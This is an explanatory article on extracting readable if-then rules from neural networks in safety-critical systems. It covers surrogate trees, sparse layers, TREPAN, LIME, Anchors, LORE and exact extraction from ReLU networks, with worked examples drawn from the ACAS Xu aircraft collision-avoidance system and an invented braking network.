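# Extracting Readable Decision Rules from Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems: Surrogate Models and Sparse Layers

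## What are surrogate models and sparse layers, and why use them in safety-critical systems?

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network's decisions as if-then statements that a person can read and check. A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs, such as sensor readings or the pixels of a scan, into outputs, such as a steering command or a diagnosis. Its developers never write down how it should decide, so there is no list of rules to look up after training. Engineers can produce one in two main ways. They can fit a simpler, readable model, called a *surrogate*, to the network's behaviour, or they can rebuild part of the network as a *sparse layer*, which has so few connections that a person can follow each of them.

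The need for readable rules is greatest in safety-critical systems. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight) defines these as systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment, such as medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. Developers must meet special requirements for verifying a design and producing evidence of its reliability before deployment, according to IEEE's reference page *Safety Critical*. These requirements are easier to meet with conventional software, which usually starts from written requirements that a reviewer can check the code against. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) points out that neural networks learn only from examples, often with no such specification.

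### A network in miniature

A simple neural network might decide whether a drone should turn away from another aircraft. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, in kilometres, and the speed at which the two are closing, in tens of metres per second. Its first *layer*, a group of units that calculate in parallel, has two units. One computes 2 × speed − 1 × distance and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The multipliers 2 and −1 are *weights*, and the output is a *feature*. This feature is large when the other aircraft is near and closing fast, so an engineer might call it "urgency", though the network contains no such label. The other unit computes distance − 3, with the same cut-off at zero, so it responds only to aircraft more than 3 km away. This second feature could be called "remoteness".

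The last layer is the *decision layer*. To score each possible output, it multiplies every feature by a weight for that output and adds up the results. Say the score for "turn" is 1.5 × urgency − 0.5 × remoteness, and the score for "carry on" is 0.2 × urgency + 1 × remoteness. If the other aircraft is 2 km away and closing at 40 m/s, urgency is 6 and remoteness is 0. The scores are 9 and 1.2, so the drone turns. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) describes deep networks in general this way, as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear decision layer.

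Anyone can turn this toy example into a rule by hand: turn when urgency exceeds about 1.15 times remoteness. Real networks can't be converted this way. Training sets thousands or millions of weights through repeated small adjustments that reduce the error on the examples, and no single weight stands for a condition that somebody chose. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes the learned knowledge as "concealed in a large amount of connections".

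### The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft that may be on course to collide with another aircraft, the intruder. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

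The original design used a lookup table instead of a neural network. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of how a situation changes, partly by chance, with each action. They used this model to score every advisory in every situation on a fine grid, and stored the scores in the table. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score. The table that Julian and colleagues worked with covered 120 million grid points and took up more than 2 GB, even after the designers had thinned it by a factor of 180. That is too large for certified aircraft computers, where something under 120 MB would be small enough.

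Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed 2.4 MB, and its best advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. It was also 50 times slower than a lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. In the set of 45 that researchers have studied most, each network has six inner layers of 50 units. Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI but still far more than anyone can read.

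In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring an implementation with 45 networks, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). However, the operational logic has stayed in tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe five certified tables of 944 MB each. They treat the networks as approximations of these tables, accurate for "clear of conflict" but much less accurate when the aircraft has to turn.

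This history makes ACAS Xu an unusually good test case. The table supplies a reference answer at every grid point, whereas for most networks the right answers are unknown outside the test data. Researchers can therefore compare the table, the network that approximates it, and any readable surrogate that approximates the network.

### What engineers want rules for

The first use is finding faults before anyone relies on the system. Wong and colleagues cite skin-lesion detectors that relied on irrelevant visual artifacts. Experts uncovered most faults of this kind through long, specialised studies. A rule that mentioned the artifact would have revealed the fault.

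Engineers also want proof. Testers ran ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but its inputs vary continuously, so a dangerous advisory could occur between any two tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) makes this argument for proving properties mathematically, and presents a solver that searches for inputs on which a network violates a stated property. One property in the paper is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead within a specified range of conditions. Another is that a network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. People wrote these properties by hand, but extracted rules would have the same form, so it's tempting to run the proof on the rules instead of the network.

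After an accident, an investigator needs to know why the system gave a particular advisory at a particular moment. A remote pilot needs a much shorter explanation within seconds. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, addresses these needs in separate chapters of its AI guidance, one on explainability for development and after operations and the other on "operational explainability".

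### Fitting a surrogate

To build a surrogate, an engineer feeds many inputs to the original network, records its outputs, and fits a *white-box model* to these input-output pairs. A white-box model is one whose whole computation a person can read. The fitting does not use the true answers.

The usual choice is a *decision tree*. It starts with a question about one input, such as "is the intruder closer than 3 km?", and each answer leads to a further question until the path reaches a leaf, which holds an output. Every path from the top to a leaf is one *decision rule*. A *rule list* holds the same kind of statement in a fixed order, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the output. An invented list for ACAS Xu might read:

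- IF the intruder is closer than 2 km AND on the left, THEN strong right
- ELSE IF the intruder is closer than 5 km, THEN weak right
- ELSE clear of conflict

The standard way to grow a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), published by Leo Breiman and colleagues in 1984. CART tries every input and every useful threshold, and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure of disorder in a group is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of the group with output *i*. Take ten encounters, five in which the network outputs "turn" and five in which it outputs "carry on". The impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Suppose splitting at 3 km puts four "turn" cases in the near group, and one "turn" and five "carry on" cases in the far group. The near group has impurity 0 and the far group 0.28, for a weighted average of 0.17.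 If no other split gives a lower average, CART keeps this one and repeats the search inside each group until the tree reaches a size limit or the groups are pure. For numerical outputs, it minimises the variance within groups instead.

CART chooses each question without considering later ones, so it passes over a question that seems poor now but would allow an excellent one at the next step. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that searching for the best tree as a whole improved accuracy on new data by a few percentage points in several studies.

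Size is the more serious problem. Before settling on a network, Julian and colleagues fitted decision trees to the ACAS Xu table. Trees of up to 100 MB still gave the wrong advisory at more than 6% of grid points. Decision trees are considered white-box models, but a 100 MB tree is too large for anyone to read. Although these trees were fitted to the table rather than to a network, a network that follows the table closely is unlikely to be much easier to capture in a page of rules.

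A *global* surrogate has to match the network over all inputs, while a *local* surrogate only has to match it near one input, such as the last encounter before a crash. A local surrogate's rules can therefore be short and very simple yet still accurate near that input. But people may read them too broadly. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that local explanations can mislead people about a model's overall decision process.

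### Making a layer sparse

The other approach changes the network itself. Wong and colleagues keep the layers that compute the features and refit only the decision layer, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. In a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the resulting sparse layer uses 20 to 30 features for each category instead of 2,048, with a small loss of accuracy. A person can list those features, look at what activates each one, and see how much each counts for or against the category.

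The sparse network computes its output from these weights, so an explanation based on them describes this last step exactly. This is true only if the sparse network is the one deployed. If the dense original still controls the aircraft, the sparse network is another approximation of it, and somebody has to measure how closely the two match. The features are also still computed by all the earlier layers, which are as opaque as before.

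The choice between surrogate models and sparse layers depends largely on the inputs. ACAS Xu has seven, each with a name and a unit, so a pilot can understand rules about them. Its decision layer is already small, with 50 features and five outputs, and most of what makes the network hard to interpret is in the earlier layers. Pruning the whole network makes it less accurate: when Julian and colleagues tried this to make their large network faster, its rate of wrong advisories had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone. In an image classifier, by contrast, a rule about the brightness of a single pixel helps nobody, but a feature that responds to feathers might.

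### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* measures how well a surrogate matches the original network. *Accuracy* measures how often it is right. Write *S* for the surrogate, *N* for the original network, *h* for the true answer and *D* for the distribution from which the inputs *x* come. Then, in a form equivalent to Zhou's:

$$\text{fidelity}(S) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[S(x) = N(x)]$$

$$\text{accuracy}(S) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[S(x) = h(x)]$$

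The *fidelity gap* is one minus fidelity, together with the question of where the disagreements lie. (For numerical outputs, a measure such as R² takes the place of simple agreement.) Four invented encounters show how the two scores come apart:

| Encounter | True answer | Network | Surrogate | Surrogate matches network? | Surrogate correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn | turn | turn | yes | yes |
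| 2 | turn | carry on | carry on | yes | no |
| 3 | turn | carry on | turn | no | yes |
| 4 | carry on | carry on | turn | no | no |

The surrogate's fidelity and accuracy are both 50%, but different encounters count toward each. In encounter 2, it makes the same mistake as the network, which raises its fidelity and lowers its accuracy. Its correct answer in encounter 3 lowers its fidelity because the network is wrong there.

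All four cases occur in real data. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik fitted trees to networks that predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The networks were right 92.2% of the time and the trees 90.8%, and the trees agreed with the networks 95.9% of the time (their fidelity). Because there are only two parties, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. These figures therefore imply that the trees repeated the networks' mistakes in about 6.45% of cases, corrected them in 1.35%, and added mistakes of their own in 2.75%.

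Zhou draws a general dilemma from this. Wherever the network errs, a surrogate must either copy the error or correct it, so it can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly faithful to the network unless the network is perfect. If the readable model will replace the network, accuracy matters and fidelity doesn't. If the network stays in service and the rules are there to explain it, fidelity matters, and encounter 3 is a failure because someone who read the rules would expect the drone to turn when it would actually carry on.

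Bewley argues in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) that the problem gets worse for a *policy*, a rule or network that chooses an action in each state of a changing system. No state has a predefined correct action, so a policy is judged by the outcome of the whole run. Even the ACAS Xu table is only a convenient reference for comparison. Julian and colleagues' final networks departed from it and still had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions over 10 million simulated encounters, about 145 per million compared with 147 for the table. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance either. In driving experiments that Bewley describes, the largest trees agreed with the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen samples, but medium-sized trees were around twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

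The score also depends on *D*. An engineer can sample the states that the network visits, the states that the surrogate would visit if it were in control, or states chosen because they are dangerous. Bewley notes that each choice generally gives a different fidelity. If the network outputs "clear of conflict" in 95 of every 100 sampled encounters, a surrogate with the single rule "always clear of conflict" has a fidelity of 95%, but it misses every turn that the network advises.

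## How can rules be extracted by querying the network?

Anyone who can run a network can collect its outputs for as many inputs as they like without seeing its weights. Researchers call methods that extract rules from these input-output pairs alone *pedagogical*, because the network acts as a teacher for the readable model. *Decompositional* methods instead use the network's weights and unit activations, and *eclectic* methods combine both approaches. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) describes decompositional methods as highly faithful but computationally demanding, and pedagogical methods as easier to scale and usable with any architecture.

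Rules extracted by querying the network generalise from the inputs chosen for sampling. Testing every possible rule against the network isn't practical. Even with only 15 yes/no inputs, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, rules that join conditions with "and", since a rule can require each input to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it. The usual solution is to grow a decision tree and read the rules off its paths.

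### TREPAN

The classic example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995 and used to produce the congressional voting trees described earlier. An algorithm such as CART works from a fixed set of examples, and every split divides them further. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients, so three even splits would leave fewer than 40 at each node, too few to choose the next split well. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating as many new inputs as it needs and using the network to label them.

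It begins by labelling the training examples with the network's outputs. At each node, it compares possible questions by how well they separate the outputs, much as CART does. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. If only 40 training examples reached a node, it generated the other 960.

TREPAN generates an artificial example by drawing a value for each input from the range and frequencies in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the current node. If the path includes "closer than 3 km" and "closing faster than 40 m/s", every new encounter must meet both conditions. However, TREPAN models each input's distribution separately, so it ignores correlations. In medical data, it could create a patient whose age and test results would never occur together. The network still produces an output for this patient, and the tree may use some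 of its questions to describe that output.

The best simple question then becomes the starting point for an *m-of-n* question, which tests whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. An invented example is "at least two of: closer than 3 km, closing faster than 40 m/s, directly ahead". TREPAN adds one condition at a time, either leaving *m* the same or raising it by one, and keeps changes that improve the split. These questions are compact, since "at least 5 of 10" covers 252 different combinations of five conditions, but they are harder to follow than a single comparison.

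CART-style algorithms usually finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node where it could gain the most fidelity:

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Here reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node *n*. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. A node that receives 10% but matches on 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. A node becomes a final leaf when further queries make it sufficiently certain that nearly all inputs there get the same output. Craven and Shavlik required less than a 5% chance that fewer than 95% of those inputs did. They also limited each tree to 15 questions.

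| Dataset | Inputs | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average questions per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |

The voting trees averaged 11.2 questions. On all four datasets, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees that the standard algorithm C4.5 grew directly from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. TREPAN's trees were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 questions.

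For the promoter data, the same calculation as for the voting data shows that the trees corrected the network in about 5.7% of cases and repeated its mistakes in only 3.8%. Someone reading these rules to find faults would therefore have missed most of the network's errors. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with one inner layer of at most 40 units.

Engineers still use the basic method. Alsowail and colleagues fitted a CART tree to a network that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. The resulting 14 rules were right 89% of the time, compared with 94% for the network. The paper defines fidelity but gives no figure for it, and the two accuracies imply only that it lies between 83% and 95%. Removing three rules raised accuracy to 92% but may have lowered fidelity, because the discarded rules could have described mistakes the network makes.

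### Optimal trees

Like CART, TREPAN chooses one question at a time. Suppose a network advises a turn if the intruder is on the left and descending or on the right and climbing, but not otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the side nor the vertical direction is any use alone, so a step-by-step algorithm may start with something irrelevant. A search over whole trees would find the right pair of questions. It looks for the surrogate *S* that minimises

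$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[S(x_i)\neq N(x_i)] + \lambda\,|S|$$

The first term is the share of *n* sampled inputs on which *S* disagrees with the network *N*. The second term penalizes size, where |*S*| is the number of leaves in a tree or rules in a list, and λ sets how much fidelity an extra rule must add to be worth including.

Problems of this kind are hard in general, but Vidal and Ferry report that leading solvers for one major class of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. For smaller problems, a solver can prove that no tree of a given size does better on the sample than the one it found. If the best tree with 15 questions has a fidelity of 90%, for example, the engineer knows that a better algorithm won't help and that raising the fidelity means accepting a larger tree or changing the network.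 But the proof covers only the sampled inputs, and it doesn't account for how errors build up when a policy acts over time, a problem that the later method VIPER addresses.

### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

Networks with very different weights can be equally accurate, and some are easier to imitate than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced *tree regularisation*, which steers training towards networks that a small tree can match. Training normally adjusts the weights *W* to reduce the error on the examples. Tree regularisation adds a penalty:

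$$\min_W \; \sum_i \text{loss}\big(y_i, N_W(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

To calculate Ω(*W*), the method fits a decision tree to the outputs of the network with weights *W*, then averages the number of decision nodes each input passes through. If half the patients reach a leaf after two nodes and half after six, Ω is 4. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the total number of nodes because it reflects the work of following a typical prediction by hand. A tree can have a few long branches for unusual patients without a large penalty.

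Standard training requires calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the penalty, and a fitted tree doesn't provide this. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second small network to estimate Ω directly from the weights. They trained it on sets of weights, from recent stages of training and from random draws, for which they had fitted a tree and measured the true average path. Training took less than twice as long as with a standard penalty.

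Wu and colleagues tested tree regularisation on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and 53,236 patients with HIV. The sepsis networks used 35 vital signs and laboratory results, updated hourly, to predict five outcomes. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. When the trees used an average of 2 to 10 questions, tree regularisation raised AUC on the sepsis tasks by 0.05 to 0.1 compared with the alternatives. For predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells in HIV patients, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at 10 to 15 questions.

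Keeping the trees readable still limited accuracy. Wu and colleagues consider paths of up to 25 questions short enough to follow by hand, but the network for predicting mechanical ventilation needed a tree with an average path of 60 to reach an AUC of 0.88. The method also did not make the trees especially faithful. They matched the networks on 81% of test cases for death in hospital, 88% to 93% for the other sepsis outcomes, and 84% to 93% for HIV.

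A sepsis specialist who examined the trees found the ventilation rules sensible because they used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. However, this tree was the least faithful of the sepsis trees. Its predictions differed from the network's in almost one case in five, so the network itself might not follow the strange rules. To check, an engineer would need to run such patients through the network.

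A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), gives each region of the input space its own small tree, for example one for each band of a standard organ-failure score. A single tree would either lose detail or become very large. In some cases, penalising a single tree produced networks that were inaccurate and still needed long trees to describe them, while the regional version consistently achieved a good balance between accuracy and tree size.

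### Explaining one decision at a time

A regional tree still covers many patients. If an investigator only wants to understand one decision, a local surrogate is enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies *z* of the input *x*, runs them through the network, and fits a linear model *S* to the results. Copies close to *x* count for more:

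$$\min_S \; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(N(z) - S(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In this formula, *N*(*z*) is the network's score for one output, such as the probability of "turn", and *d* is the distance between two inputs. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has 37% of the weight of *x* itself, and one at 2σ has about 2%. The symbol *z*′ stands for a description of *z* that a person can understand, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. *S* can use at most *K* of these features, so the explanation is a short list of weights.

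Such a list can expose a fault that an accuracy score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The classifier wasn't a neural network, but LIME works the same way on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

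Another problem is that nothing in a list of weights indicates how far from *x* it applies. In a review that includes "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly apply this to "not good". The same team's second method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) presented in *Anchors*, gives an if-then rule instead: if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model will almost always output "positive". A rule *A* that applies to *x* qualifies as an *anchor* if

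$$\Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}[N(z) = N(x)] \geq \tau$$

Here *D*(·|*A*) is the distribution of altered copies that satisfy the rule. The left-hand side is the rule's *precision*, which is fidelity within the area the rule covers. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

The basic search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each available condition, and keeps the one with the highest estimated precision. It concentrates its queries on the leading candidates until the best one is clear, and repeats the process until a rule meets the threshold with sufficient confidence. If several rules qualify, the search selects the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of sampled inputs to which a rule applies.

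The guarantee depends on the distribution *D*. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches of the dog and covered the rest with other pictures. They call the resulting distribution "quite unrealistic". In an aircraft, the threshold allows the rule to fail in 5% of cases, and those cases could all lie in one type of encounter.

A third method, LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), fits a small decision tree to samples around *x*. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes generating these samples with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes and recombines copies of *x* over ten rounds, favouring those closest to *x* in each round. Half of the search looks for inputs that get the same output as *x*, and the other half for inputs that get a different one, so the samples concentrate near the boundary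 where the output changes.

The path that *x* follows through the tree becomes the rule. LORE also finds *counterfactual rules*, the paths to a different output that require the fewest changes to *x*. In the paper's loan example, the rule is that the model refuses applicants who are 25 or younger, have no job and ask for more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule is that it would accept someone over 25 who asked for 5,000 or less.

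Accident investigators would value counterfactual rules because they often want to know what would have led to a different advisory. However, these rules were much less reliable than the main rules. In tests on three datasets with three types of model, LORE's tree gave the same output as the model for 96% of the explained inputs, but the two agreed only 59% of the time when the researchers changed an input just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule.

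### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

All three methods depend on which inputs they sample, as the toy collision-avoidance network from the previous section shows. Its score for "turn" exceeds its score for "carry on" by 1.3 × urgency − 1.5 × remoteness. We can vary only the distance in the encounter at 2 km with a closing speed of 40 m/s. Between 1 and 3 km, remoteness stays at zero, so a straight-line fit gives distance a weight of −1.3 per kilometre. If the samples are spread evenly from 0 to 8 km, remoteness affects many of them, and the weight becomes about −2.3. Distance now looks almost twice as important, even though the network and the encounter are the same. Both weights are correct for their ranges, but someone who sees only one can't tell how much it depends on the range chosen.

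The LORE researchers compared several ways of choosing the neighbourhood. Trees fitted to the 100 nearest real records had an average fidelity of 0.855, measured as an F1 score. Adding random inputs raised this to 0.904, and the genetic algorithm reached 0.993. However, the researchers scored each tree on the same samples they had used to fit it, so the neighbourhood affected the test as well as the tree. On the inputs being explained, a simpler scheme that balanced the two outputs by random oversampling did slightly better than the genetic algorithm, at 96.8% against 96.2%.

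Even with fixed settings, random sampling can change the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns about this uncertainty in LIME. The LORE researchers measured it for rules by running LORE and Anchors ten times on each input and comparing the features in the resulting rules. An overlap of 1 means two rules use the same features. For neural networks, the average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.83 for LORE, depending on the dataset, and between 0.53 and 0.79 for Anchors. Two investigators could therefore get different reasons for the same advisory. A developer who knows the sampling method can also train a network so that the resulting explanations are misleading.

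### Local surrogates for deeper networks

A surrogate that is too simple can't match the network even in a well-chosen neighbourhood. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares LIME with three surrogates, a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a soft tree. An ordinary tree can give completely different outputs for an intruder at 2.99 km and one at 3.01 km. A soft tree replaces each threshold with a smooth curve, tanh(γ*u*), where *u* is how far the input lies above the threshold, so its output changes gradually. To build the soft tree, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary tree, convert it into a small neural network with the same structure, and fine-tune that network to match the original one.

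The original network in the main comparison had four inner layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. The table gives local fidelity as R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
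| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

In a second experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added inner layers to the network step by step. With three or more inner layers, the linear model's R² often fell below 0.2. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers, while that of soft trees stayed much higher.

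They conclude that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating deep networks, but their table doesn't support such a strong claim. When the network had four inner layers, the linear model still scored 0.886 for diabetes and beat both trees on Ames house prices. Sampling matters too. GLIME, a version of LIME that keeps the linear model but samples differently, scored 0.913 on Ames house prices and 0.825 on breast cancer, beating the soft tree on both.

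Soft trees are also harder to read. In the experiments γ was 1, so before fine-tuning, an input 0.1 above a threshold produces a signal of about 0.1, whereas an ordinary tree would give 1. The output then blends several leaves, so any single path through the tree only approximates how the surrogate works. For handwritten digits, soft-tree explanations also varied more between repeated runs, with an average similarity of 0.816 compared with 0.980 for the linear model.

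### A fidelity figure for each rule

One score for a whole surrogate can hide a bad rule. In an ordinary decision tree, the confidence of a leaf is the estimated probability that its output is correct. In a surrogate tree the labels come from the network, so, as State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX*, the same number is the fidelity at that leaf. An invented surrogate for a collision-avoidance network shows why this is useful:

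| Output of the rule | Share of encounters | Fidelity of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 90% | 99% |
| Weak right | 7% | 90% |
| Strong right | 3% | 60% |

The overall fidelity is 97.2%. Yet in four out of ten encounters where the surrogate outputs "strong right", the network does something else.

State and colleagues' tool, REASONX, prints this figure beside each rule and, on request, the rule's coverage. Users can also set a minimum. A minimum of 0.8 would remove the "strong right" rule, leaving a visible gap instead of an unreliable rule.

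A rule for a rare situation may cover too few examples to estimate well how often it agrees with the network, but an engineer can generate more inputs that meet the rule's conditions, as TREPAN does. If the rule and the network agree on all 1,000 independent queries, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the distribution the engineer sampled. REASONX samples uniformly when it checks rules for alternative outcomes, and State and colleagues caution that this ignores correlations between inputs, so fidelity on real data may differ.

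## Can exact rules be read from the network's weights?

Rules extracted by querying a network depend on the inputs sampled. An engineer who can also see the weights can, in principle, derive rules that hold for every input. The units in the toy collision-avoidance network are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which compute ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0) and are very common in modern networks. A ReLU is *on* when its output is positive and *off* when its output is zero. Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the inputs. There are finitely many on/off patterns, so a finite list of rules describes the network exactly.

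### A braking network worked out by hand

Take an invented network that decides whether a vehicle should brake. Its inputs are the closing speed *v*, in metres per second, and the distance *d* to an obstacle, in metres. It computes the score

$$s = 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-10) - \text{ReLU}(d-30)$$

and brakes if *s* is greater than 5. Two units give four patterns:

| Speed unit | Distance unit | Region | Score | Brakes when |
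|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | *v* ≤ 10, *d* ≤ 30 | 0 | never |
| off | on | *v* ≤ 10, *d* > 30 | 30 − *d* | never |
| on | off | *v* > 10, *d* ≤ 30 | 2*v* − 20 | *v* > 12.5 |
| on | on | *v* > 10, *d* > 30 | 2*v* − *d* + 10 | *d* < 2*v* + 5 |

The two braking conditions combine into one rule: brake when *v* > 12.5 and *d* < 2*v* + 5. If *v* is above 12.5, then 2*v* + 5 is above 30, so every distance up to 30 m satisfies *d* < 2*v* + 5. If *d* is above 30 m but below 2*v* + 5, then *v* must be above 12.5. The rule agrees with the network on every input, including untested ones.

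A CART-style surrogate tests one input at a time, so it can't represent the slanted line *d* = 2*v* + 5. It might learn "brake when *v* > 12.5 and *d* ≤ 57.5", where 57.5 is halfway between the values of 2*v* + 5 at 12.5 and 40 m/s. The two rules disagree in two triangles between the slanted line and the flat one, which cross at 26.25 m/s. Each triangle is 13.75 wide and 27.5 high. If *v* is uniform between 0 and 40 and *d* is uniform between 0 and 100, the triangles cover 378 of the 4,000 units of area, so the fidelity is about 90.5%.

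In half of the disagreements, all at speeds above 26.25 m/s, the tree fails to brake when the network would. At 40 m/s the network brakes for anything nearer than 85 m, but the tree brakes only for things nearer than 57.5 m. These cases are dangerous if the tree replaces the network. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the other triangle, where the tree brakes and the network doesn't, is the greater worry. At 15 m/s and 50 m, for example, a reader of the tree would expect the vehicle to brake, but it wouldn't.

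A bigger tree can approximate the slanted line with a staircase, using a separate distance threshold for each band of speeds. With *k* equal bands the fidelity gap is 9.45% divided by *k*, so ten bands leave a gap of about 0.9%, and no finite number of bands eliminates it. The exact rule has no gap because it tests a weighted sum of the inputs, which is easy to follow with two inputs but would be hard for anyone to interpret with 50.

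### Exact trees for deeper networks

The same calculation works at any depth. Each unit in the first layer receives a linear formula in the inputs and, depending on whether it is on or off, passes on that formula or zero. The second layer adds up multiples of these, which again gives linear formulas, and so on to the output. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the inputs sharing a full pattern σ are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

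$$W_i x + b_i > 0 \ \text{ for units that are on}, \qquad W_j x + b_j \le 0 \ \text{ for units that are off}$$

Within this region the network computes a single formula, *N*(*x*) = *W*<sub>σ</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>σ</sub>. The region is also convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear programming, a fast, standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, is well suited to questions about such regions.

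*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this to turn a network into a decision tree automatically. At each node, the algorithm splits on a unit that could be either on or off for the inputs that arrive there. When no such unit remains, every output's score is a linear formula, and the algorithm splits on which score is higher. A node becomes a leaf once one output has the highest score everywhere in the node's region.

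Before each split, the algorithm uses a linear program to check that both sides contain at least one input, which prunes paths that no input can follow. For example, in the branch where *v* ≤ 10, a later unit that switches on only above 12.5 m/s can never be on, so the algorithm doesn't split on that unit. For the braking network, the algorithm gives six leaves, one for each of the first two rows of the table and two for each of the others. Merging the leaves that have the same output gives the single rule.

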